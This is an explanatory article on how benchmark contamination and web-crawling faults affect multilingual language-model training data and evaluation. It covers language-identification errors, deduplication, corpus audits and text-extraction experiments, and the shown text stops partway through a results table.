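# Data contamination and crawling errors in multilingual benchmarks

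## How web pages and test questions become training data

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A multilingual model does this in many languages. Its developers usually report its ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most of the text that these models learn from comes from the web. Many benchmarks are on the web too, because their items came from web pages or were published there later. Data contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Crawling errors are faults that arise when software collects web pages in bulk, such as leftover menus, garbled letters, text in the wrong language and repeated pages. These errors can spoil both the training data and benchmarks that draw on the same pages.

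Test items can enter a model's training data during either pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of plain text, the corpus, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody labels this text for any task, but the model can still do tasks because, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains, a user can phrase almost any task as the beginning of a text whose continuation is the answer. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the same model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

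### From web page to corpus

A hypothetical web page, a Swahili guide to keeping poultry, has a menu at the top, a cookie notice, and the sentence "Kuku hutaga mayai kila siku" ("Hens lay eggs every day") somewhere in the middle.

Some companies run their own crawlers, but many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that began in 2007. Its crawler requests each page and stores the server's reply, but it cuts off very long pages, so text can be lost at this stage. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since, according to an erratum to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024).

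The page is then available in two forms. A WARC file (Web ARChive) holds the raw reply, including the full HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page. A WET file (WARC Encapsulated Text) holds only the plain text that Common Crawl's software extracted from that HTML. WET files are convenient because nearly all of their content is text, whereas using WARC files means parsing the HTML, which takes time and computing power. But the WET software keeps text from every part of the page. The sample WET record in Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide is the Wikipedia article on Saturn, and it opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu", "Donate" and a couple of dozen similar lines, known as boilerplate.

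WET files have had other faults. *esCorpius* (2022), which describes a Spanish corpus, notes that a phrase with one word in bold can come out as three separate pieces. If the poultry page sets "mayai" in bold, its sentence could become "Kuku hutaga", "mayai" and "kila siku". Common Crawl's *Charset Detection Bug in WET Records* describes another bug, present until November 2016, in how pages were handled if they did not use UTF-8, now the usual character encoding. Unaccented Latin letters have the same codes in most encodings, so a bug like this mostly affects languages with accents or other scripts, and has little effect on English and Swahili.

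**Text extraction.** Developers who want cleaner text than WET files provide can run an extraction program on the HTML in the WARC file. A common choice is trafilatura, which tries to keep only the main content. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, took this approach because of the boilerplate in WET files. The program may still leave in a cookie notice, or it may mistake a useful table, such as one about chicken feed, for a navigation menu and remove it.

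**Language identification.** A classifier, usually a small and fast one that works on short sequences of characters, gives each page a language label and a confidence score. The pipeline keeps the page if the score is above a threshold. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are dropped or get another label. Closely related languages, such as Swahili and Comorian, are easy to confuse. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), whose *FineWeb2* pipeline covers more than a thousand languages, point out that small languages are so rare on the web that even a good classifier produces bad collections for them. Suppose a crawl has a million pages, 100 of them in Comorian. If the classifier finds all 100 but also gives the Comorian label to one in a thousand of the others, the "Comorian" corpus will contain 100 Comorian pages and about 1,000 pages that aren't in Comorian.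 Messy web text makes identification harder, and *CommonLID* (2026), a paper on testing these classifiers, reports that they still perform poorly on it for many languages.

**Deduplication.** Crawls are full of copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open English-language model, lists the causes: repeated crawls of one site, near-copies on different pages, and boilerplate that recurs everywhere. Exact copies are simple to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short code (a hash) and compare the codes. For near-copies many pipelines use a method with the name MinHash. In the version that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb, the program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words, computes 112 hash values from them, and arranges these in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. Let *s* be the number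 of five-word runs that both documents contain, divided by the number that occur in either. The chance of a match is then

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

which is about 77% at *s* = 0.75 and about 5% at *s* = 0.5. The program keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates.

Deduplication misses some near-copies and discards some pages that share a template but differ in the part that matters. Counting words also requires software to detect where words end, which is harder in Thai or Chinese, where writers put no spaces between them. Deduplication always leaves one copy, so a test question that appeared on fifty identical pages will still appear on one.

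**Quality filtering.** Developers next use rules of thumb to identify text that is not proper prose. These rules flag text with too much repetition, too few of the language's most common words, an unusual average word length, or too many lines without final punctuation. Developers first tuned most of these rules on English. Chinese words have fewer characters on average and German words have more, so a limit that suits English can discard good text or keep bad text in other languages. The order of the steps varies, and some pipelines filter before they deduplicate.

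In pretraining, the model learns to predict all the text that remains after filtering, including any cookie notices. If a million pages still contain a cookie notice, a good deal of the training goes toward predicting those notices.

### From test question to web page

In a hypothetical example, an author writes a test question in English, a translator puts it into Swahili, and the correct answer to both versions is C.

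| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these animals lays eggs? | Ni yupi kati ya wanyama hawa anayetaga mayai? |
| A | goat | mbuzi |
| B | bat | popo |
| C | hen | kuku |
| D | cow | ng'ombe |

Multilingual benchmarks are usually built by translation. Translations from English make up 56% of the dataset–language pairs that Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. In a multiway parallel test set, every item is translated into every language the benchmark covers and the versions are aligned sentence by sentence, so each question exists in dozens of versions.

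A benchmark's author uploads the test files, with the answer key, to a public site so that others can use them. A research paper then prints one of the questions as an example, a teacher copies it into an online quiz, a blogger explains the answer, and someone else includes it in a new benchmark. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large corpora, lists similar routes for real test items. It also lists items that were originally taken from the internet and items that match online text by coincidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) names two more routes that don't involve web crawling: fine-tuning sets that contain questions much like those in a benchmark, and developers who deliberately train on test items to raise their scores.

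Crawlers collect these pages like any others. A tidy quiz page in correct sentences may well pass filters that remove the poultry guide. Some copies of the question include the answer, and others don't. Language identification separates the English and Swahili versions, so either can reach the corpus without the other. If only the English version does, a developer who searches the corpus for the Swahili wording will find nothing.

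### Accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. On a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds one time in four, so the scale in practice begins at 25%, the chance level. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that knows 20% of the answers will score about 40%. Penedo and colleagues correct for this in FineWeb2 with the formula

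(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which turns 40% back into 20%, and they count any score below chance as zero. The correction is rough, since a real model that does not know the answer may lean towards option A, or may be able to rule out the goat. Luck plays a part as well. On a test of 400 such questions the standard error of pure guessing is about two percentage points, so a score of 27% is weak evidence that the model knows anything.

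### Three ways a score can mislead

**The model trained on the item.** The quiz page with the English hen question and its key is in the pretraining corpus. When the question comes up in the test, the model may choose C because it has stored that answer, whether or not it could have worked it out. This is contamination, even if the corpus contains a reworded version of the question. If the training copy is in English and the test is in Swahili, it is cross-lingual contamination. In an idealised case, a model that would get 40% on fresh questions and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test can expect to score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%. Models do not retain everything they train on, so finding an item in the corpus is a reason to doubt the score but is not enough to work out how far off it is.

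**Noisy text changed what the model learned.** This time the corpus contains no copy of the question, but much of its Swahili part consists of menus, broken sentences and Comorian pages, so the model learns poor Swahili. It does not understand "anayetaga" ("that lays") and guesses. The score is accurate for this model but misleading as evidence about something else. For example, someone might conclude that the model's design does not suit Swahili, when the same design might have done well with cleaner text.

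**The benchmark item is damaged or duplicated.** Suppose a question asks which of four animals lays eggs, and option B in the Swahili file is "bata" (duck) instead of "popo" (bat). Two options are now correct, but the answer key lists only the hen. A model with perfect Swahili will get the item right about half the time, and if one item in twenty has a flaw like this, the model can expect to score no more than 97.5%. Machine translation also leaves cruder errors, such as English words in the middle of a question. If the hen question appears twice in the test, it counts double, and the test has fewer independent questions than its size suggests.

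These faults can occur together. A model that memorised the English question and its answer key might choose "kuku" every time on the damaged Swahili item, and so outscore a model that reads the Swahili correctly.

### Other uses of the word "contamination"

The field has no unified definition of data contamination, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025). The narrowest definition requires the identical item to appear in both the training data and the test data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also counts test items that appear in the training data with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. It acknowledges that this is debated, because it is hard to tell whether a model answers a reworded question from memory or by reasoning.

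In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) offer a test for translations. An item counts as leaked if keeping the benchmark private would have kept the item out of the corpus. A Swahili translation of the hen question is therefore a leaked item, but the poultry guide is not, because it would be online anyway. A page that happens to contain the fact behind a question is ordinary training material. It is harder to classify a page that was used to write the question, as often happens with reading tests. Angulo and colleagues give this its own category, "derivative" contamination, and *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends treating test data as compromised if the web page it came from gives the answer away. Under the definition by items and close equivalents, this is not contamination, though it is a good reason to be wary of the score.

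Split leakage occurs within a single dataset and can happen without any crawling error. Suppose someone collects ten thousand Swahili quiz questions and divides them at random into a training part and a test part. The hen question was on two of the quiz sites, and one copy lands in each part. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on the training part then trains it on a test item. A model that never trained on this dataset is unaffected, unless the question also reached its corpus from the web. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) uses "data leakage" and "data contamination" interchangeably, but distinguishes overlap with the pretraining corpus from overlap with the fine-tuning data. The second is much easier to check, since researchers usually have both parts of the dataset.

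"Contamination" can also refer to text in the wrong language, which need not have anything to do with tests. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, use "language contamination" for non-English text in corpora treated as English. Penedo and colleagues likewise describe the corpora of small languages as "contaminated" with pages in larger related languages. A Comorian corpus full of Swahili poultry guides would be contaminated in their sense even if it contained no test questions.

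## What inspections of crawled text have found

The most direct way to learn what a crawled corpus contains is to read some of it. An auditor draws a random sample of lines or pages, decides whether each is usable text in the language on its label, and reports the share that is. Auditors look for wrong-language text, boilerplate and garbled characters. Their samples reveal little about contamination, because test items are too rare to turn up in a hundred lines.

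### The 2021 audit of 205 corpora

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined 205 corpora from five public collections in *Quality at a Glance*, and several later audits follow their method. Each corpus covers one language or language pair. The OSCAR and mC4 corpora contain text in a single language. The CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix corpora contain pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other, which developers use to train translation systems. Fifty-one volunteers, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, read about 100 random lines from each corpus, with one rater per line.

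Raters coded each line as correct, incorrectly translated, in the wrong language, or not language (such as product numbers or broken characters). They could also mark a correct line as boilerplate or as only a word or short phrase. Two choices raised the number of lines rated correct. A menu or "latest articles" link counted as correct if it was in the right language, and the team asked raters to be forgiving because it wanted an upper bound on quality.

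| Collection | Corpora audited | Correct lines, every language counted equally | Correct lines, languages weighted by size | Corpora with no correct line in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 0 |

The two averages differ because the collections contain far more text in some languages than in others. English alone makes up 36% of the sentences in mC4 and 43% of those in OSCAR, and the largest languages are almost free of errors. Suppose a collection has 98 million English lines, all correct, and two small languages with a million lines each, of which a tenth are correct. The average over languages is 40%, while the average over lines is 98%. The average over languages is more useful to someone building a model for one of the small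 languages, while the average over lines is more useful to someone training on the whole collection. Developers had tested these collections mostly on larger languages, which helps to explain why nobody had reported the problem.

The team deliberately included at least the ten smallest corpora in each collection, and small corpora tended to be worse, so the equally weighted average isn't an estimate for languages in general.

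Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no correct lines, and 87 were less than half correct. A corpus with 3% correct lines would produce a sample of 100 with none about one time in twenty, so the corpora behind those fifteen samples may contain some correct lines, but too few to be of much use.

The faults varied by collection. In WikiMatrix, 68% of the sentence pairs were mistranslations, with each language weighted equally. These were often sentences with the same structure but different facts, such as an English sentence about the British prime minister paired with a Dutch sentence about the Dutch prime minister. In CCAligned, 31% of lines were not language. In mC4, the largest problem was text in the wrong language, at 16%. Much of its Shona corpus was Kinyarwanda and much of its Hawaiian corpus was Twi, a language of Ghana, because the software that sorted the pages had no label for the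 true language and assigned the label of one that looked similar. The "Japanese in Latin letters" corpus included Spanish, French and Portuguese.

Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the labels of a sixth collection, JW300, and found that 48 of its 417 language codes belonged to sign languages. The text under those codes was mostly English or Spanish, probably because the crawled pages had videos with sign-language interpreters. The "English–Zambian Sign Language" corpus paired English sentences with copies of themselves.

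### Why language identification fails for rare languages

In the earlier Comorian example, a classifier that missed nothing still produced a corpus with ten wrong pages for every right one. The same arithmetic applies to any rare language. Let *p* be the share of crawled pages that are in the language, *r* the recall (the share of those pages that the classifier finds) and *f* the false positive rate (the share of all other pages that it wrongly gives the label). The precision, meaning the share of labelled pages that really are in the language, is

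*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the Comorian example, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *f* is 0.1%. With a more realistic recall of 99%, precision is about 9%.

On a benchmark with 100 languages in equal amounts, *p* is 1 in 100, and the same classifier has a precision of 91%. It fails on the crawl even though its recall and false positive rate are the same there. To reach 90% precision on the crawl, it could mislabel no more than about one page in 90,000.

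Current classifiers are far from that. *CommonLID* pooled six test sets, compared seven classifiers on the 76 languages that all of them cover, and reported average false positive rates from 0.1% to 1.4%. At 1.4%, less than 1% of the corpus in the example would be correct. Averages also hide the worst cases, because errors are concentrated in languages that resemble a bigger neighbour. *ConLID* (2025), which presents another classifier, reports false positive rates because even a low rate does a lot of damage when other languages dominate the crawl.

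In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers for up to 1,629 languages that did about as well on held-out text as the best published ones. But when people read the web corpora these classifiers had produced, they found that for many of the rarer languages, only around 5% of the text was in the right language. The causes were the imbalance between languages, differences between web text and the training text, the similarity of some languages, and models that were too simple. Using lists of words typical of each language, together with a stronger classifier, raised the median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%.

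Web text is still harder to classify by language than clean text. Volunteers, mostly from the language-technology field, labelled 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages for CommonLID. F1, the usual measure of a classifier, combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb2, has an average F1 of 96.5 on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it has labels for. Part of the gap may arise because the two sets don't cover the same languages. On the other hand, the volunteers only saw pages that some existing classifier had already assigned to a language, so the test excludes text that all the classifiers miss.

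A language classifier can mislabel text when it has no label for that language in that script. HPLT, a European research consortium, publishes web text in nearly 200 languages. For the release that Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe in *HPLT 3.0*, the classifier had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic letters but none for Serbian in Latin letters, which is also widely used. It labelled much of the Latin text as Bosnian, and a manual check found that 66% to 75% of the pages labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a sign of this problem that is visible from corpus sizes alone. In corpora built with one pipeline for all languages, the Bosnian part is considerably larger than the Serbian part, although Serbian has more speakers.

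In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) added the missing label and another for text that isn't language. Without the second, a classifier has to assign computer code and broken characters to a language, and some small languages become what the team calls a "trash bin". This happened to Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, in HPLT 3.0.

Stricter filtering removes more errors but also more correct text. Fedorova and colleagues tried keeping a label only when their classifier and GlotLID agreed, which gave the fewest false positives on three general benchmarks. On posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two classifiers never agreed, so the rule kept nothing. When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered CCAligned with a stronger classifier, the correct share of its Lingala corpus rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter also removed half of the correct sentences.

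### What later audits found

Some developers now inspect their own corpora before release. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues at Google did this for *MADLAD-400* (2023). Two of them divided up 498 languages and looked at 20 documents in each. They couldn't read most of the languages, so they judged whether the text looked plausible and searched the web for clues. The team dropped 79 languages, mostly because the text was largely noise or there was very little of it. They noted problems with boilerplate in 15 languages and with very short documents in 42.

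They also found garbled text. Many South and Southeast Asian scripts have a sign, the virama, that removes the vowel from a consonant, and in some corpora it had been separated from its letter. Much Burmese text online uses an older encoding, Zawgyi, which turns into nonsense if software reads it as standard Unicode. The team could repair both faults automatically, but only after someone had noticed them. The final filters reduced the median number of documents per language from 27,000 to 1,700.

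FineWeb2 covers too many languages for this treatment, so Penedo and colleagues used an automatic measure of wrong-language text. For each language, they listed words that are common in it and rare elsewhere, then counted the documents that contained none of them. The share of such documents exceeded 10% in about a third of some 1,900 languages, and for those languages the team removed most of the suspect documents. The measure can still accept a Swahili page as Comorian if it contains one typical Comorian word, and it may reject a genuine page that is too short to contain a listed word. For some languages, such as English-based pidgins, the lists were too strict, so the team also kept pages whose web address indicated the language.

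Slovak, like the other languages under the 10% line, got no such filter. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent search the 26.5 million Slovak documents for suspicious patterns and write a rule for each one. A native speaker then judged pages without knowing which rule had selected them. Two of the rules picked out Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak pages. One covered 0.12% of the corpus, and the speaker confirmed 53% of its labelled pages as faulty. The other covered 0.17%, and the speaker confirmed 81%. Wrong-language text is therefore a minor problem in the Slovak corpus, as far as these rules could detect it.

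For the HPLT 3.0 inspection, native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents in each language. They marked wrong-language text, "artifacts" (such as leftover menus, run-together headings and cut-off text) and "unnatural" text (such as keyword lists and obvious machine translation). The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for some of the languages.

| Language | Wrong language | Artifacts | Unnatural |
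|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75% | 52–62% | 3–8% |
| Asturian | 19–31% | 2–9% | 2–8% |
| Yoruba | 4–11% | 7–16% | 0–5% |
| English | 0–1% | 29–43% | 0–5% |
| Japanese | 0–1% | 47–61% | 13–23% |
| Czech | 0–1% | 4–7% | 24–30% |
| German | 0–1% | 0–3% | 5–13% |

Wrong-language text is concentrated in languages closely related to a much larger one, as the base-rate argument predicts. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) also reported a wrong-language share of 31% in the previous release for Asturian, which classifiers confuse with Spanish. Artifacts don't follow this pattern and are common in English and Japanese. English pages were rated ten times worse than German ones even though the same software processed both, so some of the difference is probably due to how strictly the raters judged.

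*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a new Somali corpus, reports that 17.3% of the "cleaned" Somali text in HPLT's second release consists of exact copies. One likely reason is that this release removed duplicates only within each crawl or group of crawls, so a page collected by several crawls could appear several times. HPLT 3.0 removes near-copies across crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese. The average share of unique text segments rose from 52% to 73%.

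### Bible pages and Wikipedia stubs

For most languages, the text that survives cleaning comes from very few sources. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language–script pairs, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Kudugunta and colleagues noted large amounts of Bible text in 141 of their 498 languages. There is often little else online, but the classifiers add to the imbalance because, for many languages, they are trained mostly on scripture and so recognise it best. The resulting text may be clean and in the right language, but a model trained on it learns little about how people write news or messages. Some benchmarks also take their text from the Bible or Wikipedia.

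Wikipedia is less clean than its reputation suggests. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) describes filtering the non-English editions for duplicates and for text in the wrong script. Most of the characters removed by the script filter came from low-resource or extinct languages. Small editions also rely heavily on automation. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares how different editions treat the same topics, 44 of 106 Swahili articles (42%) showed signs of being produced by a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 13% of all the articles checked. These figures are approximate because the study identified bots by their usernames, and articles made this way aren't necessarily bad.

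Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, is a more extreme case. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the 2021 error codes to 100 examples from each of several corpora, with one native speaker as the rater. In CulturaX, a large multilingual corpus, 7% of the Lombard sample was usable. The other 93% was boilerplate, nearly all of it stubs about towns and bus or railway stations that bots had generated from a template. In HPLT 3.0, 12% of the sample was usable, and most of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. In the Lombard–English part of NLLB, which nominally contains 8.7 million sentence pairs, 1% of the sample was usable.

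The CulturaX figure depends heavily on whether boilerplate counts as usable text. Signoroni and Rychlý excluded it. Kreutzer and colleagues counted it as correct, and by their rule the same sample would be 100% correct. The shares of text they reported as correct in 2021 may therefore include a good deal of boilerplate.

### Machine-translated and mass-produced text

The 2021 codes also had no category for text that is in the right language but that no speaker wrote, such as machine translation. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), who built the Yiddish model *MameLoshnLM*, found that at least 30% of the roughly 144,000 pages in the Yiddish part of mC4 were machine-translated. Another 22% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script, and only 42% came from known Yiddish sources. To classify the pages, they looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatically generated language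 versions of a site, ran a second classifier over all the pages, and checked hundreds of domains by hand.

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, tried to measure machine translation on the web across 90 languages. They took sentence pairs that software had matched as translations in Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 and joined pairs that shared a sentence, so that "hello"–"hola" and "hello"–"olá" became one set in three languages. Of the 6.4 billion resulting sentences, 57.1% belonged to sets in three or more languages. That is a share of sentences that have a translation, not of the whole web. In English, for instance, only 9.4% of sentences had any translation.

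The evidence for machine translation comes from comparing smaller and larger sets of translations. Sentences in sets of eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than sentences with a single translation (68.3 against 74.5). They were also shorter and more predictable, and the share that linguists classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% to 40.1%. When the team looked up a sample of these, most came from low-effort advice articles, such as tips for new boat owners. Small languages are more exposed to machine translation, because their translated sentences belonged to sets of 8.6 languages on average, against 4.0 for the ten largest languages.

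Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of the whole web in lower-resource languages. This is plausible and consistent with the Yiddish figures, but the evidence is indirect. They measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and they could not calculate a share for the 36 smallest languages because they had no total sentence counts. Languages that translation software did not support would not show the effect.

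Those crawls end in early 2020, before chatbots made it easy to generate text in bulk. The largest fault that Šuppa and colleagues found in Slovak is a more recent content farm, a network of sites that publish machine-generated pages in quantity. It accounts for 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the corpus, and 12.3% of all the words because its pages are long. It was almost absent before 2022 and made up 38.7% of one crawl in 2023. The native speaker judged 74% of 19 labelled pages from the farm to be faulty, compared with 8% of 25 pages drawn at random. Language identification gives the farm's pages a confident Slovak label, so it didn't remove them, and neither did deduplication or the quality filters.

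The agent was also wrong once, when it reported a second farm of machine-translated pages. The speaker found a fault in only one of the 14 pages labelled. Without that check, the audit would have counted about 70,000 mostly acceptable documents as faulty.

### Samples, raters and scores

These percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest. A sample of 20 documents per language, as in MADLAD-400, will miss a fault that affects 14% of documents about one time in twenty. Samples of 100 are better, but they usually have a single rater, and raters differ. Of two people who read Czech pages for HPLT 3.0, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%. Kreutzer and colleagues found 12% of the Lombard–English pairs in WikiMatrix usable, while Signoroni and Rychlý, using the same codes, found 25%, a larger gap than random sampling would normally produce. Raters agree more about which language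 a text is in. When several CommonLID volunteers labelled the same line, they disagreed in only about 2% of cases, excluding English boilerplate, and mostly over varieties of Arabic.

Raters who don't know the language do better than one might expect, at least at spotting crude faults. Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' ratings. On OSCAR samples, the two groups chose the same code 98% of the time. On CCAligned, they agreed on the exact code 66% of the time and on whether a line was correct 79% of the time. Non-speakers can recognise broken characters, but they have little chance of noticing stilted translation or a closely related dialect.

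No audit here measured what these faults do to a model's benchmark score. Kreutzer and colleagues came closest. Across 21 languages, they compared the share of correct lines with the scores that a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data got on a trusted human-translated test. The rank correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Scores correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66) and the estimated number of correct sentences (0.73). For translation out of English, the correlation with quality fell to 0.32, which could be chance. Languages with more text on the web also tend to have cleaner text, so this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of more data.

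## Training experiments on extracting text from HTML

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a single cleaning step, which audits can't do. Researchers process one crawl in two or more ways, train models of the same design on the same number of tokens from each version, and compare the scores. Any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the step they varied. Text extraction is an early step, so a later filter can delete a menu that the extractor left in but can't restore a table that it dropped.

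### How extractors recognise the main content

Rule-based extractors rely on common patterns in web pages. Main text tends to come in long blocks with few links, while menus consist of short blocks that are mostly links. Full sentences contain many stopwords, very common words such as "the", "of" and "that". HTML tags can also help, since some web designers mark menus with `<nav>` and footers with `<footer>`, although many don't.

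jusText relies heavily on the wording. It cuts a page into blocks, such as paragraphs, headings and table cells, and first judges each block on its own. With the default settings listed in Docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0*, a block is boilerplate if links make up more than 20% of its characters. A block of more than 200 characters is content if at least 32% of its words are stopwords, and boilerplate if the share is below 30%. Blocks of under 70 characters are too short to judge, and some longer ones remain doubtful. In a second stage, jusText settles these cases by looking at the neighbours. A short block between two content blocks becomes content, while one with boilerplate on either side usually doesn't.

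trafilatura works mainly from the tags. It applies a series of rules to find the part of the page that holds the main text, tries to keep lists, tables and comments too, and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText. resiliparse uses simpler rules about tags and text patterns, which makes it fast.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) and *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describe an extractor that uses a small language model instead. A program first removes scripts and styling and cuts the page into numbered blocks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) then labels each block "main" or "other". The model can output only these labels, and the program copies the "main" blocks from the original page, so the model cannot invent text. Running the model on every page of Common Crawl would still take too much computation. Ma and colleagues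 therefore group pages that share a template, use the model to label one page per group, and turn its labels into rules for the others. This way, the model has to process only 0.4% of the pages.

### One page, two designs

Suppose an English version of the poultry guide has this HTML:

```html
<nav><a>Home</a> <a>Goats</a> <a>Poultry</a></nav>
<h1>Feeding hens</h1>
<p>Hens lay eggs for most of the year if they have enough
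to eat. The amount of feed depends on the age of the bird,
and a hen that is laying eggs needs more protein and more
calcium than a growing chick does.</p>
<table>
<tr><th>Bird</th><th>Feed per day</th></tr>
<tr><td>Chick</td><td>30 g</td></tr>
<tr><td>Hen</td><td>120 g</td></tr>
</table>
<p>Give it in the morning.</p>
<div class="box7">We use cookies. <a>Accept</a> <a>Read more</a></div>
```

The first design is jusText. The second is a simplified extractor that deletes menus, headers and footers marked with the proper tag, as well as any block whose class name contains a word like "menu" or "cookie", and keeps everything else.

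| Block | jusText | Tag rules |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | dropped (all links) | dropped (`<nav>` tag) |
| Heading | kept (content follows closely) | kept |
| Long paragraph | kept | kept |
| Feed table | dropped | kept |
| "Give it in the morning." | dropped | kept |
| Cookie notice | dropped (about half links) | kept (nothing in the tag or class name gives it away) |

The long paragraph easily passes jusText's test, with 206 characters and about 20 stopwords among its 43 words. The table cells are too short to judge on their own, so jusText classifies them by their neighbours, the long paragraph above and the cookie notice below. Because the cookie notice is boilerplate, jusText drops the cells and the short sentence after them. Losing tables is partly intentional, since *JusText*, a page from Masaryk University, where the tool originated, lists them among the things the tool removes.

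A model that labels blocks could get all six right by using the words "We use cookies" as a clue, but this depends on how well it handles the language.

Real extractors show the same trade-off between losing content and keeping boilerplate. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 of them on about 1,500 mostly English pages, checking their output for short passages that a correct extraction must include or leave out. resiliparse kept 74.5% of the required passages and 22.8% of the unwanted ones, while trafilatura kept 69.5% and 6.6%.

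### What boilerplate costs in training

The simplest experiment compares an extractor with Common Crawl's WET files, which include text from every part of the page. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) applied the same filters to WET text and to the output of two extractors. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens of each.

| Source of text | CORE (22 tasks) | EXTENDED (53 tasks) |
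|---|---|---|
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 |

Both columns are average accuracies in percent, corrected for guessing. The paper's text reports a gain from extraction of "at least 2.5 points" on CORE, while the scores in its table differ by 3.4 and 3.8 points. The gain on the wider set of tasks is much smaller, at 0.3 points for trafilatura. *AICC* mistakenly cites this result as an improvement of more than 2.5 points on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for which the comparison gives no separate score.

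WET text also gave worse results in other experiments. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the average score was 40.6 with WET files and between 44.0 and 44.7 with resiliparse, trafilatura or jusText. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner Pretraining Corpus Curation with Neural Web Scraping*, trained smaller models on Common Crawl pages and compared trafilatura with a basic parser that keeps nearly all text, as WET files do. Models with 410 million parameters averaged 31.8 over eight English tasks with the basic parser and 38.4 with trafilatura. On pages from another crawl, ClueWeb22, the gap was only about two points, so the harm from boilerplate depends on the pages.

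Xu and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted clean text from other sources. Models trained on the basic parser's output did much worse, as one would expect if their training data included menus and banners. The filters in *DataComp-LM* ran after extraction but evidently didn't remove enough of the boilerplate in WET files to close the gap. Extractors also leave in some boilerplate, and the HPLT 3.0 audit found leftover menus.

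### Three extractors on the same crawl

Removing boilerplate clearly helps, but it is less clear whether the choice of extractor matters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText on the same crawl and put each output through the same filters and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one.

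The filters run on the extracted text, so if one extractor leaves a menu in and another removes it, the same page can fail the quality filter in one version and pass in the other. Deduplication adds to the difference because it may keep one copy of a page under one extractor and a different copy under another. This effect seems minor, since the pool shrank by only 7–8% when the team combined the pages from all three extractors and removed near-copies again.

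The table shows results for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained the models in the first two rows on general web text, and added pages that contain tables or code for the last two.

| | resiliparse | trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left after filtering | 193 billion | 135 billion | 124 billion |
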